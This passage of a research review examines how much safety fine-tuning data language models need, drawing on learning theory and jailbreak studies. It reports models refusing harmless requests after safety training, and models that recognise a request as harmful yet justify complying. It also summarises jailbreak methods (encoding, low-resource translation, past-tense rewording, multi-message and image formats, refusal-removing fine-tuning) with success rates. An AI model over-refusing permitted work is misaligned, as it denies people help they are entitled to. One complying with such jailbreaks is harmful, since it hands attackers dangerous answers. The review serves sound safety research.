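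They also argue that "long tail" misdescribes the problem, because the rarity of safety-critical events matters and the shape of the distribution doesn't. This is right for learning any one kind of event, since β appears in neither the theorem nor the requirement of 1/(d × p²). But the shape does affect how much data is needed to cover many kinds. If all dangerous situations were equally rare, enough data for one would be enough for nearly all of them, whereas in a Zipf tail there is always a rarer situation that needs more data.

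One proposed remedy is to train only on data about rare events. Overrepresenting rare requests in safety fine-tuning has a similar effect. Under the squared rule, making a request a thousand times more common in the training data reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of a million.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

So far, we have assumed that cases come up at random. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, ask how much more data a classifier needs when an adversary can alter its inputs.

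In Schmidt and colleagues' main model, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs in one class scatter randomly around a central point, and inputs in the other scatter around its mirror image. Each number carries a little evidence about the class and a lot of noise, but the evidence adds up over all d numbers while most of the noise cancels. They set the noise level so that one labeled example is enough for 99% accuracy.

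The adversary can change every number by up to ε. A classifier trained on one example has copied that example's noise into its weights, so the adversary can nudge each number in the direction that the mistaken weight makes most harmful, and the effects add up. Averaging over n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, and the classifier becomes robust once n reaches ε²√d, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, a classifier does hardly better under attack than one that always gives the same answer, whatever the learning method.

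Ordinary accuracy takes one example, while robust accuracy takes a number that grows with √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the inputs have a hundred times as many dimensions, robust accuracy takes ten times as many examples. The task is the same and only the standard differs, which is good support for the view that the required reliability determines how much data is needed.

However, the gap depends on the data. In a second model, each number is either +1 or −1. The adversary can shift each number by less than 1, so the classifier can undo the attack by rounding. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

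The results on real images were also mixed. On handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, rounding the pixels greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, a network trained to resist attacks correctly classified about 87% of ordinary test images but only 47% of altered ones. It resisted nearly all attacks on its training images, so its robustness generalized poorly.

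Later work showed that the extra examples don't need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) train a classifier on a few labeled examples, use it to label many more, and then train a robust classifier on all of them. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, this method achieves robust accuracy with only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves a similar result with a single labeled example. Robust accuracy still requires more examples in total, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) finds the same gap in a more general model.

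The method also worked on real images. Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 unlabeled photographs to reach 62.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, about 5 points better than earlier methods. On photographs of house numbers, replacing the classifier's guessed labels for the extra images with the true ones raised accuracy by at most 1 point.

Irrelevant data greatly increases the number of examples needed, again because the signal is small relative to the noise. Carmon and colleagues calculate that if only a tenth of the unlabeled examples are relevant to the task, the classifier needs ten times as many relevant examples, and therefore a hundred times as many unlabeled examples in total.

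These rates don't transfer directly to jailbreaks. Schmidt and colleagues' adversary makes small changes that never alter the correct answer. A jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request, and in language even a small change often alters the correct answer. For example, someone who asks how to get back into "my account" needs help, but if "my" is changed to "her", the person may be planning a break-in.

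### When safety would need more data

These formulas are the same whether the rare cases involve safety or a capability such as chess. At an equal standard, they imply that safety training needs more data to cover rare cases only if its cases are rarer, more ambiguous, less related to one another or more exposed to attackers.

Rarity alone is a weak reason to think safety fine-tuning needs more rare-case coverage than capability training. Harmful requests are a small share of what users send, but p in the formulas is a case's share of the training data, and developers can raise it for any case they can describe, in safety or in mathematics. Cases they didn't foresee stay at their natural frequency or never appear. Safety would be at a disadvantage if it had more of these unforeseen cases than capability training, but we can't determine that from the formulas.

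Ambiguity in common cases doesn't create a difference between safety and capability training either, since a rare harmful request and a rare chemistry question in the same training mix are subject to the same noise. Ambiguity in the rare cases themselves can create one, because wrong labels push the weights the wrong way. If raters label a rare case correctly with probability q, the signal shrinks from pT to (2q − 1)pT and the data requirement grows by a factor of 1/(2q − 1)². The requirement rises by only 4% when labels are 99% reliable, but it quadruples when they are 75% reliable.

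Labels for harm are probably less reliable than labels for arithmetic. But if they are equally unreliable across all rare cases, this multiplies the data needed by a fixed amount. A case ten times rarer would still need a hundred times the data in both subjects.

Safety fine-tuning may need less rare-case coverage than capability training if its rare cases are more closely related to each other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the labels of their rare inputs to be completely random, so knowing one label doesn't help predict the next. That assumption fits treaty dates better than harmful requests, and so do the worst exponents in the table.

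The best argument that safety fine-tuning needs more data is that people try to defeat a model's refusals far more often than its arithmetic. But that difference comes from who picks the inputs. Schmidt and colleagues found their gap in data requirements in image classification, which is a capability, and someone determined to make a model fail at arithmetic could create a similar gap there.

### What pretraining changes

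The harshest bounds assume that the learner starts with nothing and that rare cases share nothing. A pretrained model violates both assumptions.

Suppose 1,000 unusual requests about poisons each make up 1 in 10 million training examples. If d is 1,000 and the network has to learn each request separately, it needs about 100 billion examples under the squared rule. If all 1,000 requests instead activate the same feature, an internal pattern that represents poisoning someone, they all push the same weights in the same direction. Together they make up 1 in 10,000 examples, so the network needs only about 100,000. In general, if k equally rare cases share a feature, the data requirement falls by a factor of k², as long as the combined case is still rarer than 1 in d.

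Shared structure can also change the shape of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's lookup table with data generated by hidden rules. A learner that can infer the rules does poorly until it has seen a certain number of examples. Its error then drops quickly, because the same rules apply to combinations it has never seen.

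Pretraining resembles the unlabeled data in Carmon and colleagues' experiments. It can teach a model to tell poisoning from cooking without any example of a refusal, so fine-tuning only has to teach it which of the two to refuse. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the data needed applies to methods that must work for nearly any position of the two classes. They note that a learner with prior information about the true position could need far less data.

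How much this helps depends on whether a rare request activates the feature. A request for a poison written in an unusual language probably does, at least in a large model. An encoded request may activate it only weakly, even if the model can decode the text. For safety training, that request is then close to a new case, and the poison requests the model has already learned to refuse do little to cover it.

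## What more safety examples do to attacks and to false refusals

If a pretrained model already recognizes most kinds of harm, a few safety examples should teach it to refuse plainly harmful requests, and many more of the same kind should add little protection against disguised ones. Researchers have tested this by varying the number and type of safety examples and measuring the attack success rate, which in these studies is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, usually based on one answer per request. Most of the models tested have fewer than 10 billion weights, so the exact numbers may not hold for the largest models.

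### The first few hundred examples

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary instruction data made models refuse most plainly harmful requests. *LIMA* (2023) reported that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could teach a pretrained model to follow instructions in general. These results suggest that, judged by average performance, refusing obviously harmful requests takes no more fine-tuning data than following instructions. But the two projects used different models and tests, and neither measured how much data the rare cases need.

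Recent work repeats the safety result and shows its limits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, then complied with only 2% of the requests in each of two plainly harmful sets, one of them AdvBench, but with 11 to 27% of those in four sets chosen to test resistance to jailbreaks.

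Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a similar gap with even less data. They studied s1.1-7B, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked problems, mostly in science and mathematics. The original model complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set, while s1.1-7B complied with 80.2%. Yong and Bach then retrained the original model on the same problems plus 50 safety examples, each of which reasons about a usage policy before refusing, and compliance was 4.9%. When they applied three standard kinds of jailbreak to the same requests, the retrained model's compliance rose to between 14% and 17%. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that use thousands of different tactics, compliance was 19.7%.

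The 50 examples came from a set of 1,000. Training a Llama model on the full set instead made hardly any difference, lowering attack success from 8.1% to 7.8% on StrongREJECT and from 24.6% to 21.4% on WildJailbreak. All of the examples were plain harmful requests, and Yong and Bach conclude that safety data also needs to include adversarial ones. A different training method prevented many of the remaining failures, bringing the two rates down to 0.3% and 11.3%.

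### Choosing examples by what the model gets wrong

Large safety datasets reduce attack success more when they contain jailbreaks. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, fine-tuned two small reasoning models on 40,000 examples from the training portion of WildJailbreak, which has both plain and disguised requests. Attack success fell from 19–38% to 1.0–2.5%.

The researchers also studied the internal activity of models that often complied with harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from this activity, at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. The estimate stayed high through most of the model's reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Switching off about 3% of the heads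 brought the attack success rate below 10% without any fine-tuning. These models could apparently already detect the harm, which fits the view that safety training mostly has to connect existing knowledge to behavior.

If so, the most useful examples should be the ones with the largest drop. Yin and colleagues ranked the examples by this drop and trained on only the top 700. They also tried 5,600 examples that a safety classifier picked.

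| Safety examples | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5,600 from a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The researchers call the results for 700 and 40,000 examples comparable. That is fair if the aim is to fix most of the problem with little data, but attack success averaged 5.0% across the four columns with the smaller set and 1.6% with the larger one. Cutting it to about a third took 57 times the data. If attack success fell as a power of the amount of data, the exponent would be about 0.28, and a tenfold cut would take about 4,000 times the data.

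Two points are too few to establish a curve, and these two differ in both the number of examples and how the researchers chose them. Choosing the 700 examples at random would probably have left more failures, which would make the extra data look more valuable. The WildJailbreak test prompts also come from the same collection as the training data, so they are a lenient test of rare cases.

### When safety data makes a model less safe

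More safety data can increase attack success. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 in total. The safety examples came from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table gives attack success on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks.

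| Safety data added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

About a hundred random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate of the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues blame noise in the dataset, meaning examples that don't teach safe behavior. If more than half of the labels were wrong, training would on balance teach the wrong behavior, and more data would make the model worse.

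To choose examples, the researchers compared the model's own answer to each request with the dataset's reference answer. They kept the examples where the reference answer was internally much more like a refusal than the model's own. Like Yin and colleagues' method, this looks for refusals that the model is missing. But the researchers also considered only harmful requests paired with refusals, and this filter accounts for some of the improvement. Another method, which used a similar filter and then sampled evenly across types of harm, left the Llama model at 27.9% with BeaverTails, much better than random selection but worse than adding no safety data. With Aegis, it reached 6.0%.

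The researchers also varied the amount of safety data while training models on mathematics problems. Adding more data from BeaverTails made the models less safe. A little data from Aegis reduced attack success a lot, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the models overfitted to a few patterns of risk. False refusals generally rose where attack success fell.

### The price in false refusals

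*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) shows how much safety fine-tuning can increase false refusals. The researchers sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. For 2,388 of the prompts, some answers were harmful and some were not. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the half of these that had produced harmful answers most often, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. In another version, they added an equal number of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-play with an innocent purpose.

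| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like requests | Refusal of ordinary harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 1,194 hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 1,194 random jailbreaks, plus harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. In a smaller Llama model with 3 billion weights, training on only the hardest jailbreaks cut attack success from 20.1% to 1.1% but raised refusal of harmless lookalikes from 14.3% to 90.0%. Training the 8B model on the same number of ordinary harmless requests raised its refusal of lookalikes by only 10 points, so most of that model's increase came from the jailbreak examples. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training reversed part of the increase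 but made the model somewhat less safe. Choosing the hardest jailbreaks improved safety more than choosing at random, but it also led to more refusals of harmless lookalikes.

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks and the rest are ordinary harmless requests. At the rates in the table, training on the hardest jailbreaks alone would prevent 94 harmful answers and add about 275,000 false refusals. Training that also included the lookalikes would prevent 64 harmful answers and add about 98,000 false refusals. Real traffic would give different numbers, and preventing one very harmful answer could be worth many false refusals. But a developer who looked only at attack success would choose the first version without noticing the increase in false refusals.

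Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, ran into the same problem with a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion weights. They increased the number of harmful requests behind their training data from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples, but kept only 200 general examples in the mix. False refusals nearly doubled, to 50%. Raising the general examples to 1,700 brought the rate down to 23.5%. It fell to 11.8% when they also increased the examples of helping with harmless requests from 145 to 280, with extra weight on people asking for help in a crisis. More than half of the final safety training data (1,980 examples, compared with 1,539 refusals) taught the model when not to refuse or preserved its general helpfulness.

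These rates come from tests with 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones, so a single answer changes the refusal rate by about 6 points on the harmful requests and 3 points on the harmless ones. In a larger test, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

Menezes and colleagues also report failed attempts at preference tuning. In one, an earlier version of the model learned to favor the safe answer in nearly every training pair, but when it wrote its own answers to 16 new harmful requests, it refused none of them. A developer who counted examples, or even checked how well the model had learned them, would have greatly overestimated its coverage.

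The wording of safety examples also affects false refusals. Kim and Kim compared several versions of the same 256 examples. Models trained on ordinary refusals, which open with an apology and then explain the reason, often refused innocent requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about blowing up a balloon. On XSTest, a set of such requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave helpful answers to only 39%. This rose to 71% when the researchers deleted the apology and kept the explanation, and to 80% when they made sure that each explanation named the specific harmful act. Compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 2% to 4 or 5%.

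A fixed refusal opening causes trouble partly because a model can easily associate it with a single word. In another experiment, Kim and Kim kept the standard opening only in the roughly 50 examples whose requests contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it, such as those about photography, fell from 88% to 72%. When they chose a different word, compliance with those requests stayed at 88% or above. About 50 examples changed the model's behavior on many new requests, but part of what it learned was to avoid a word. Models seem to learn a better lesson from explanations, as they did in Anthropic's training on reasons.

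### Attacks that the training left out

A developer can't collect examples of every attack in advance, but could respond quickly when a new one appears. Peng and colleagues tested this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one observed example of each jailbreak strategy, automatically generated many similar ones, and used them to build defenses. The best defense, a separate classifier that blocks suspicious inputs, cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on further jailbreaks of the observed kinds and more than 15 on an out-of-distribution set.

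One example per strategy gave a great deal of protection, although the classifier trained on many generated variations of each example. The defense was about 16 times less effective on the out-of-distribution set, judging by those two factors. Someone also has to notice the first example of a new attack, which may have already done harm by then.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained the model itself to refuse. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added one group at a time to the training data, fine-tuning only a small set of extra weights. The training also protected against jailbreaks from other collections, but to very different degrees. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on SG-Bench fell from 36.6% to 25.0%, then 5.1%, then 1.7%. On WildJailbreak it fell more slowly, from 40.1% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%. Each step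 added both new types of jailbreak and new examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Several of these studies used WildJailbreak, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Study | Safety examples | Requests in those examples | Attack success on WildJailbreak after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach, Qwen model | 50 | Plain | 19.7% |
| Kim and Kim, Llama model | 256 | Plain | 19% |
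| Yong and Bach, Llama model | 1,000 | Plain | 21.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, 8B model | 700 | Plain and jailbreaks, from WildJailbreak | 6.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues, 8B model | 1,194 | Jailbreaks, from WildJailbreak | 2.1% |
| Mou and colleagues, Llama model | 15 jailbreak types | Jailbreaks, from another collection | 1.5% |
| Mou and colleagues, Qwen model | 15 jailbreak types | Jailbreaks, from another collection | 14.6% |

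When models were trained on plain requests, about a fifth of the jailbreaks still worked, whether the model had seen 50 examples or 1,000. Fewer worked when the training data included jailbreaks. This comparison is loose because the studies used different judges and starting models, and some of the models trained on jailbreaks were more resistant to begin with. Still, we would expect these results if a model quickly learns to refuse a whole kind of request and then needs examples of another kind rather than more of the same.

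### How easily later training removes refusals

A small amount of training can remove refusals as well as add them. The 1,000 worked problems used to train s1.1-7B contained nothing harmful, yet they removed most of its refusals. According to Yong and Bach, the training made the model more likely to comply in general, and its reasoning often justified helping, for example by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had identified the request as harmful or illegal earlier in its reasoning. With the 50 safety examples added, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained this kind of justification, but it no longer led the model to comply.

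Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can also weaken refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, usually improved performance on the task and also weakened refusals. Someone who only wants a better mathematics model therefore has a reason to choose the higher rate, which does more damage to safety.

A person can deliberately remove a model's refusals. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, fine-tuned 13 open models on 1,000 harmless examples that they had altered for this purpose. They also tested three commercial models with a larger dataset. Safety scores fell by about 50 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B's score on AdvBench fell from 94% to 34%, compared with 88% after plain fine-tuning. None of the data was harmful, so a company that lets customers fine-tune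 its models could not prevent this just by screening out harmful examples.

Narrow safety training can suppress a model's capabilities as quickly as safety can be lost, so safety may not be a thin layer on top of much sturdier capabilities. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a Mistral model on only 4,000 refusals of jailbreaks. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 56.7% to zero, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.8% to 6.3%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model can't simply have forgotten the answers. The researchers read the outputs of models trained this way and found that they often refused harmless instructions.

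Adding 12,000 general examples restored the exam score to 55.5%, but attack success was then 29.4%. When the researchers instead trained only a small set of extra weights on the refusals, the exam score was 53.4% and attack success was 7.2%. With the same 4,000 safety examples, attack success was 0%, 7% or 29%, depending on the other training data and which weights could change.

The fact that models lose refusals easily is therefore weak evidence that safety training needs more rare-case coverage than capability training. It is better evidence that developers have to include some safety data whenever they train a model further. In the studies here, the amount needed was small (50 examples or about 1% of the training data), provided that the examples were good.

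### What the tests can measure

In most of these experiments, the failure rate falls from tens of percent to a few percent, and the tests are too small to measure much lower rates. At 95% confidence, a model that refused all 313 requests in StrongREJECT could still fail on almost 1% of similar ones. Tests of this size therefore can't show whether the next tenfold cut takes far more data than the last.

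Testing each prompt once also hides rare failures. When Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of their 5,000 prompts, the 8B model gave at least one harmful answer to 48% of the prompts. On their test set, where they took only the model's most probable answer, attack success before training was 11.5%. The two sets of prompts were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the number of tries, since many prompts succeeded only once in 64. The researchers also used a single answer per prompt to measure the 2.1% attack success that remained after training, so an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed considerably more often.

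None of these studies trained a capability to the same failure rate for comparison. An experiment that did this could give a model equal numbers of safety examples and capability examples, such as unusual chemistry problems, then measure how quickly its failure rate on rare cases of each kind fell. It would also have to hold false refusals constant as the safety data grew. Every version of the 8B model that Gupta and colleagues trained on jailbreaks refused more harmless lookalikes than the original did, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have remained at the original false refusal rate.

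## Whether safe behavior carries over to unfamiliar inputs

Mismatched generalization predicts that a model that refuses harmful requests in plain English will answer some of them when they are put in an unfamiliar form. Researchers have tested this by encoding requests, translating them, changing their tense and splitting them over several messages. For a fair test, they also have to check how well the model handles harmless requests in the same form. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 50% in Zulu. If it also follows only half as many ordinary instructions in Zulu, its safety has dropped no more than its capability.

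### Encoded requests

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods of getting GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests. They used 32 prompts from the developers' own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and classified each answer by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the prompts when they were written in plain English, and Claude complied with none. When both the request and the answer were in a standard text encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude with 38%.

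When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and refused 88%, while Claude refused 97%. Unless the models refused simply because the text was encoded, they recognized most of the harmful requests, and their refusals carried over. Most of the harmful compliance came from combining an unusual request with an unusual kind of answer.

The researchers also ran one harmless request through each method. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the encoded one, and 91% of its answers to encoded harmful requests were unclear, so its 3% compliance rate reflects a missing skill rather than good safety training. GPT-4 could follow encoded instructions, which supports mismatched generalization. But a single harmless request per method can't show how much the encoding reduced GPT-4's ability, or whether it reduced its safety more.

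Combining methods often worked better. When Wei and colleagues added the encoding to two methods that exploit competing objectives, GPT-4 complied with 56% of the prompts and Claude with 66%. Alone, none of the three methods exceeded 34% for GPT-4 or 38% for Claude. If the three succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 61% of the prompts for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude. Only Claude's result is above that estimate, which suggests that the combination opened a new gap, as the hypothesis in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* would predict.

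Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. The training also made Claude too cautious about role-play, since the model refused a harmless request in the same form. But Claude was still vulnerable to other attacks, with at least one other method working for each of the 32 prompts.

### Translated requests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated the 520 AdvBench prompts into 12 languages and gave them to GPT-4. Four of the languages were low-resource, meaning that little digital text exists in them. The table shows those four, English and Bengali.

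| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The study's best-known figure is 79%, the share of prompts that worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages.

Yong and colleagues did not test GPT-4's capability in these languages separately, but we can estimate it roughly from the unclear answers, many of which were nonsense, misreadings or translations of the request. If we count all the unclear answers as comprehension failures and exclude them, GPT-4 refused 24% of the remaining requests in Zulu and 14% in Hmong, compared with 99% in English. Poor comprehension is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in safety, though it may explain some of it,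 since a model can respond on topic without fully understanding the request. The harmful answers also seemed less detailed than those from an English jailbreak.

These results let us compare refusals with instruction-following, which is fairer than the usual comparison of safety fine-tuning with all of pretraining because GPT-4 learned both behaviors partly through fine-tuning. In Zulu, GPT-4 still followed more than half of the harmful instructions, while its refusals mostly disappeared. Wei and colleagues also concluded from encoded requests that instruction-following generalized better than safety. But OpenAI has not said how many examples of each behavior GPT-4 was trained on, so instruction-following may have carried over further because GPT-4 saw more examples of it.

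Later research shows the problem persisted in smaller models. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports tests of three open models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, sorts the languages into four tiers by how much text is available. Every model tested became sharply less safe between the second and third tiers. This looks more like one large gap covering many languages than a separate gap for each. But mixing languages and changing the script each produced a different pattern of failures, so a developer who tested only plain translations would miss some of them.

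### Questions about the past

Putting a request in the past tense is an even simpler change, and large models can certainly read past-tense English. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about what people did in the past. They made 20 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

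GPT-4o's compliance rose from 1% with direct requests to 88%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0% to 53%. Under a stricter automatic judge, the new rates were 65% and 25%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single attempt at each request worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. Questions about the future worked less often, 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude.

The researchers did not run a separate capability test, but the answers show that the models understood the questions. However, changing the tense also changes the meaning slightly. A question about how people once made a weapon could come from a history student, and such questions are treated as harmless in ordinary text. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, sometimes noted that a request might be harmful and then answered because it was about history. This looks more like misjudging which requests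 to refuse than failing to recognize harm in an unfamiliar form. Many of o1-preview's answers were also too general to help an attacker much, although the judge counted 78% of the requests as successes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests. Every training mix had the same number of refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations. The table gives approximate conversation counts, calculated from the proportions in each mix.

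| Ordinary conversations added | Attack success | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not seen. This would not have worked if each combination of subject and tense needed its own examples. But limiting false refusals took many more ordinary conversations than refusals. With 7,500 ordinary conversations, the false refusal rate was still 22%, and with 19,300, the attack still worked on about a quarter of the requests. The researchers expect more data to improve this trade-off between false refusals and successful attacks.

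The experiment measured false refusal on harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. The model may have learned to refuse legitimate questions about history, and the false refusal rates would not show it. The experiment also didn't test whether training on past-tense refusals protects against other kinds of rewording.

Other results suggest that such protection is limited. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried an older attack that adds strings of odd characters to a request. It worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to requests reworded in the past tense.

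### Ciphers and the ability to read them

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) measured capability and safety on the same unfamiliar inputs. They gave five models encrypted texts and asked only for the original text. A correct answer has to match the original exactly, so scoring requires no judgment of quality. For each of nine ciphers, they used 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful answers.

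The models could decode only ciphers that are common in ordinary text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly perfect on some of these, but every model did poorly on harder ciphers. The table shows how often two models recovered the exact text from two of the easier ciphers.

| Model and cipher | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar cipher | 99% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse code | 95% | 61% |
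| GPT-4o, Caesar cipher | 90% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, Morse code | 86% | 86% |

Claude apparently declined to decode about a third of the harmful instructions, so its safety training carried over to ciphers, but only partly. GPT-4o decoded harmful instructions in Morse code as readily as harmless texts. The two models could read Morse code almost equally well, so the difference between them must come from how the companies trained them, not from capability.

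However, exact matches can exaggerate refusals. On another cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but a measure that gives credit for partly correct text fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so small decoding errors probably caused most of the drop in exact matches. The results also don't show whether a model would carry out a harmful instruction after decoding it. Maskey and colleagues tested how models react to harmful text inside a cipher, and they count refusing to decode it as overcautious.

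### The same request in different structures

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared requests that had the same meaning but different structures, because changing a request's tense or subject can change how harmful it is. They presented the text in one message or several, and either typed it or showed it in one or more images. A model would solve this generalization problem if a safe response to one version guaranteed a safe response to every equivalent version.

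The tested models were far from this. Average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single-message attacks and 24.1% for multi-message attacks, but different requests often succeeded in the two formats. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one. When asked to answer in Welsh, a preview version of GPT-4 complied with 58% of harmful requests in one message but only 4% of the same requests over several. Results from one format would therefore be a poor guide to results from the other.

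Broomfield and colleagues also show that poor comprehension can lower the attack success rate. Requests in images succeeded 22.4% of the time in English but only 8.6% in Welsh and Tamil. The models properly understood only 2.8% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images, compared with 44.8% of those in text, and the researchers' measure counts a failure to decode a request as a safe response. Without a capability check, the models could therefore seem safer in the rarer languages. The researchers report no similar check for the comparison between one message and several.

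An unusual input structure can stop safety training from working, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they look like attacks. One Claude Sonnet model refused 69% of harmless requests in the unfamiliar image formats.

One fix needs no new safety examples. Before GPT-4o answers, it rewrites the input as a plain English instruction. If it refuses this version, the system returns the refusal. Otherwise, GPT-4o answers the original. On the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, the fix cut attack success from 44% to 6% and raised false refusals from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter from NVIDIA, cut attack success to 7% but had a false refusal rate of 42%.

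GPT-4o evidently could understand these inputs and had the training to refuse them, and rewriting the inputs let it apply that training. For gaps of this kind, better use of the model's existing capabilities can replace a lot of rare-case coverage. However, the test included only two attacks and 90 harmless requests, and an attacker could look for inputs that the model rewrites badly.

### How a model produces a refusal

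Two accounts of what happens inside a model help to explain these results. One appears in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, the model learns to begin with a refusal but not to stop once an answer is underway, so an attack only has to get the model to start answering.

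An experiment by Wei and colleagues is consistent with this. A method that made GPT-4 begin its answer agreeably worked on 22% of the prompts, but only on 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. The account may also explain why encoding the answer weakened safety so much, since encoded text is unlikely to begin with a standard refusal. If the account is right, adding training requests about more subjects would not fix the weakness, but training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer might protect it across many subjects.

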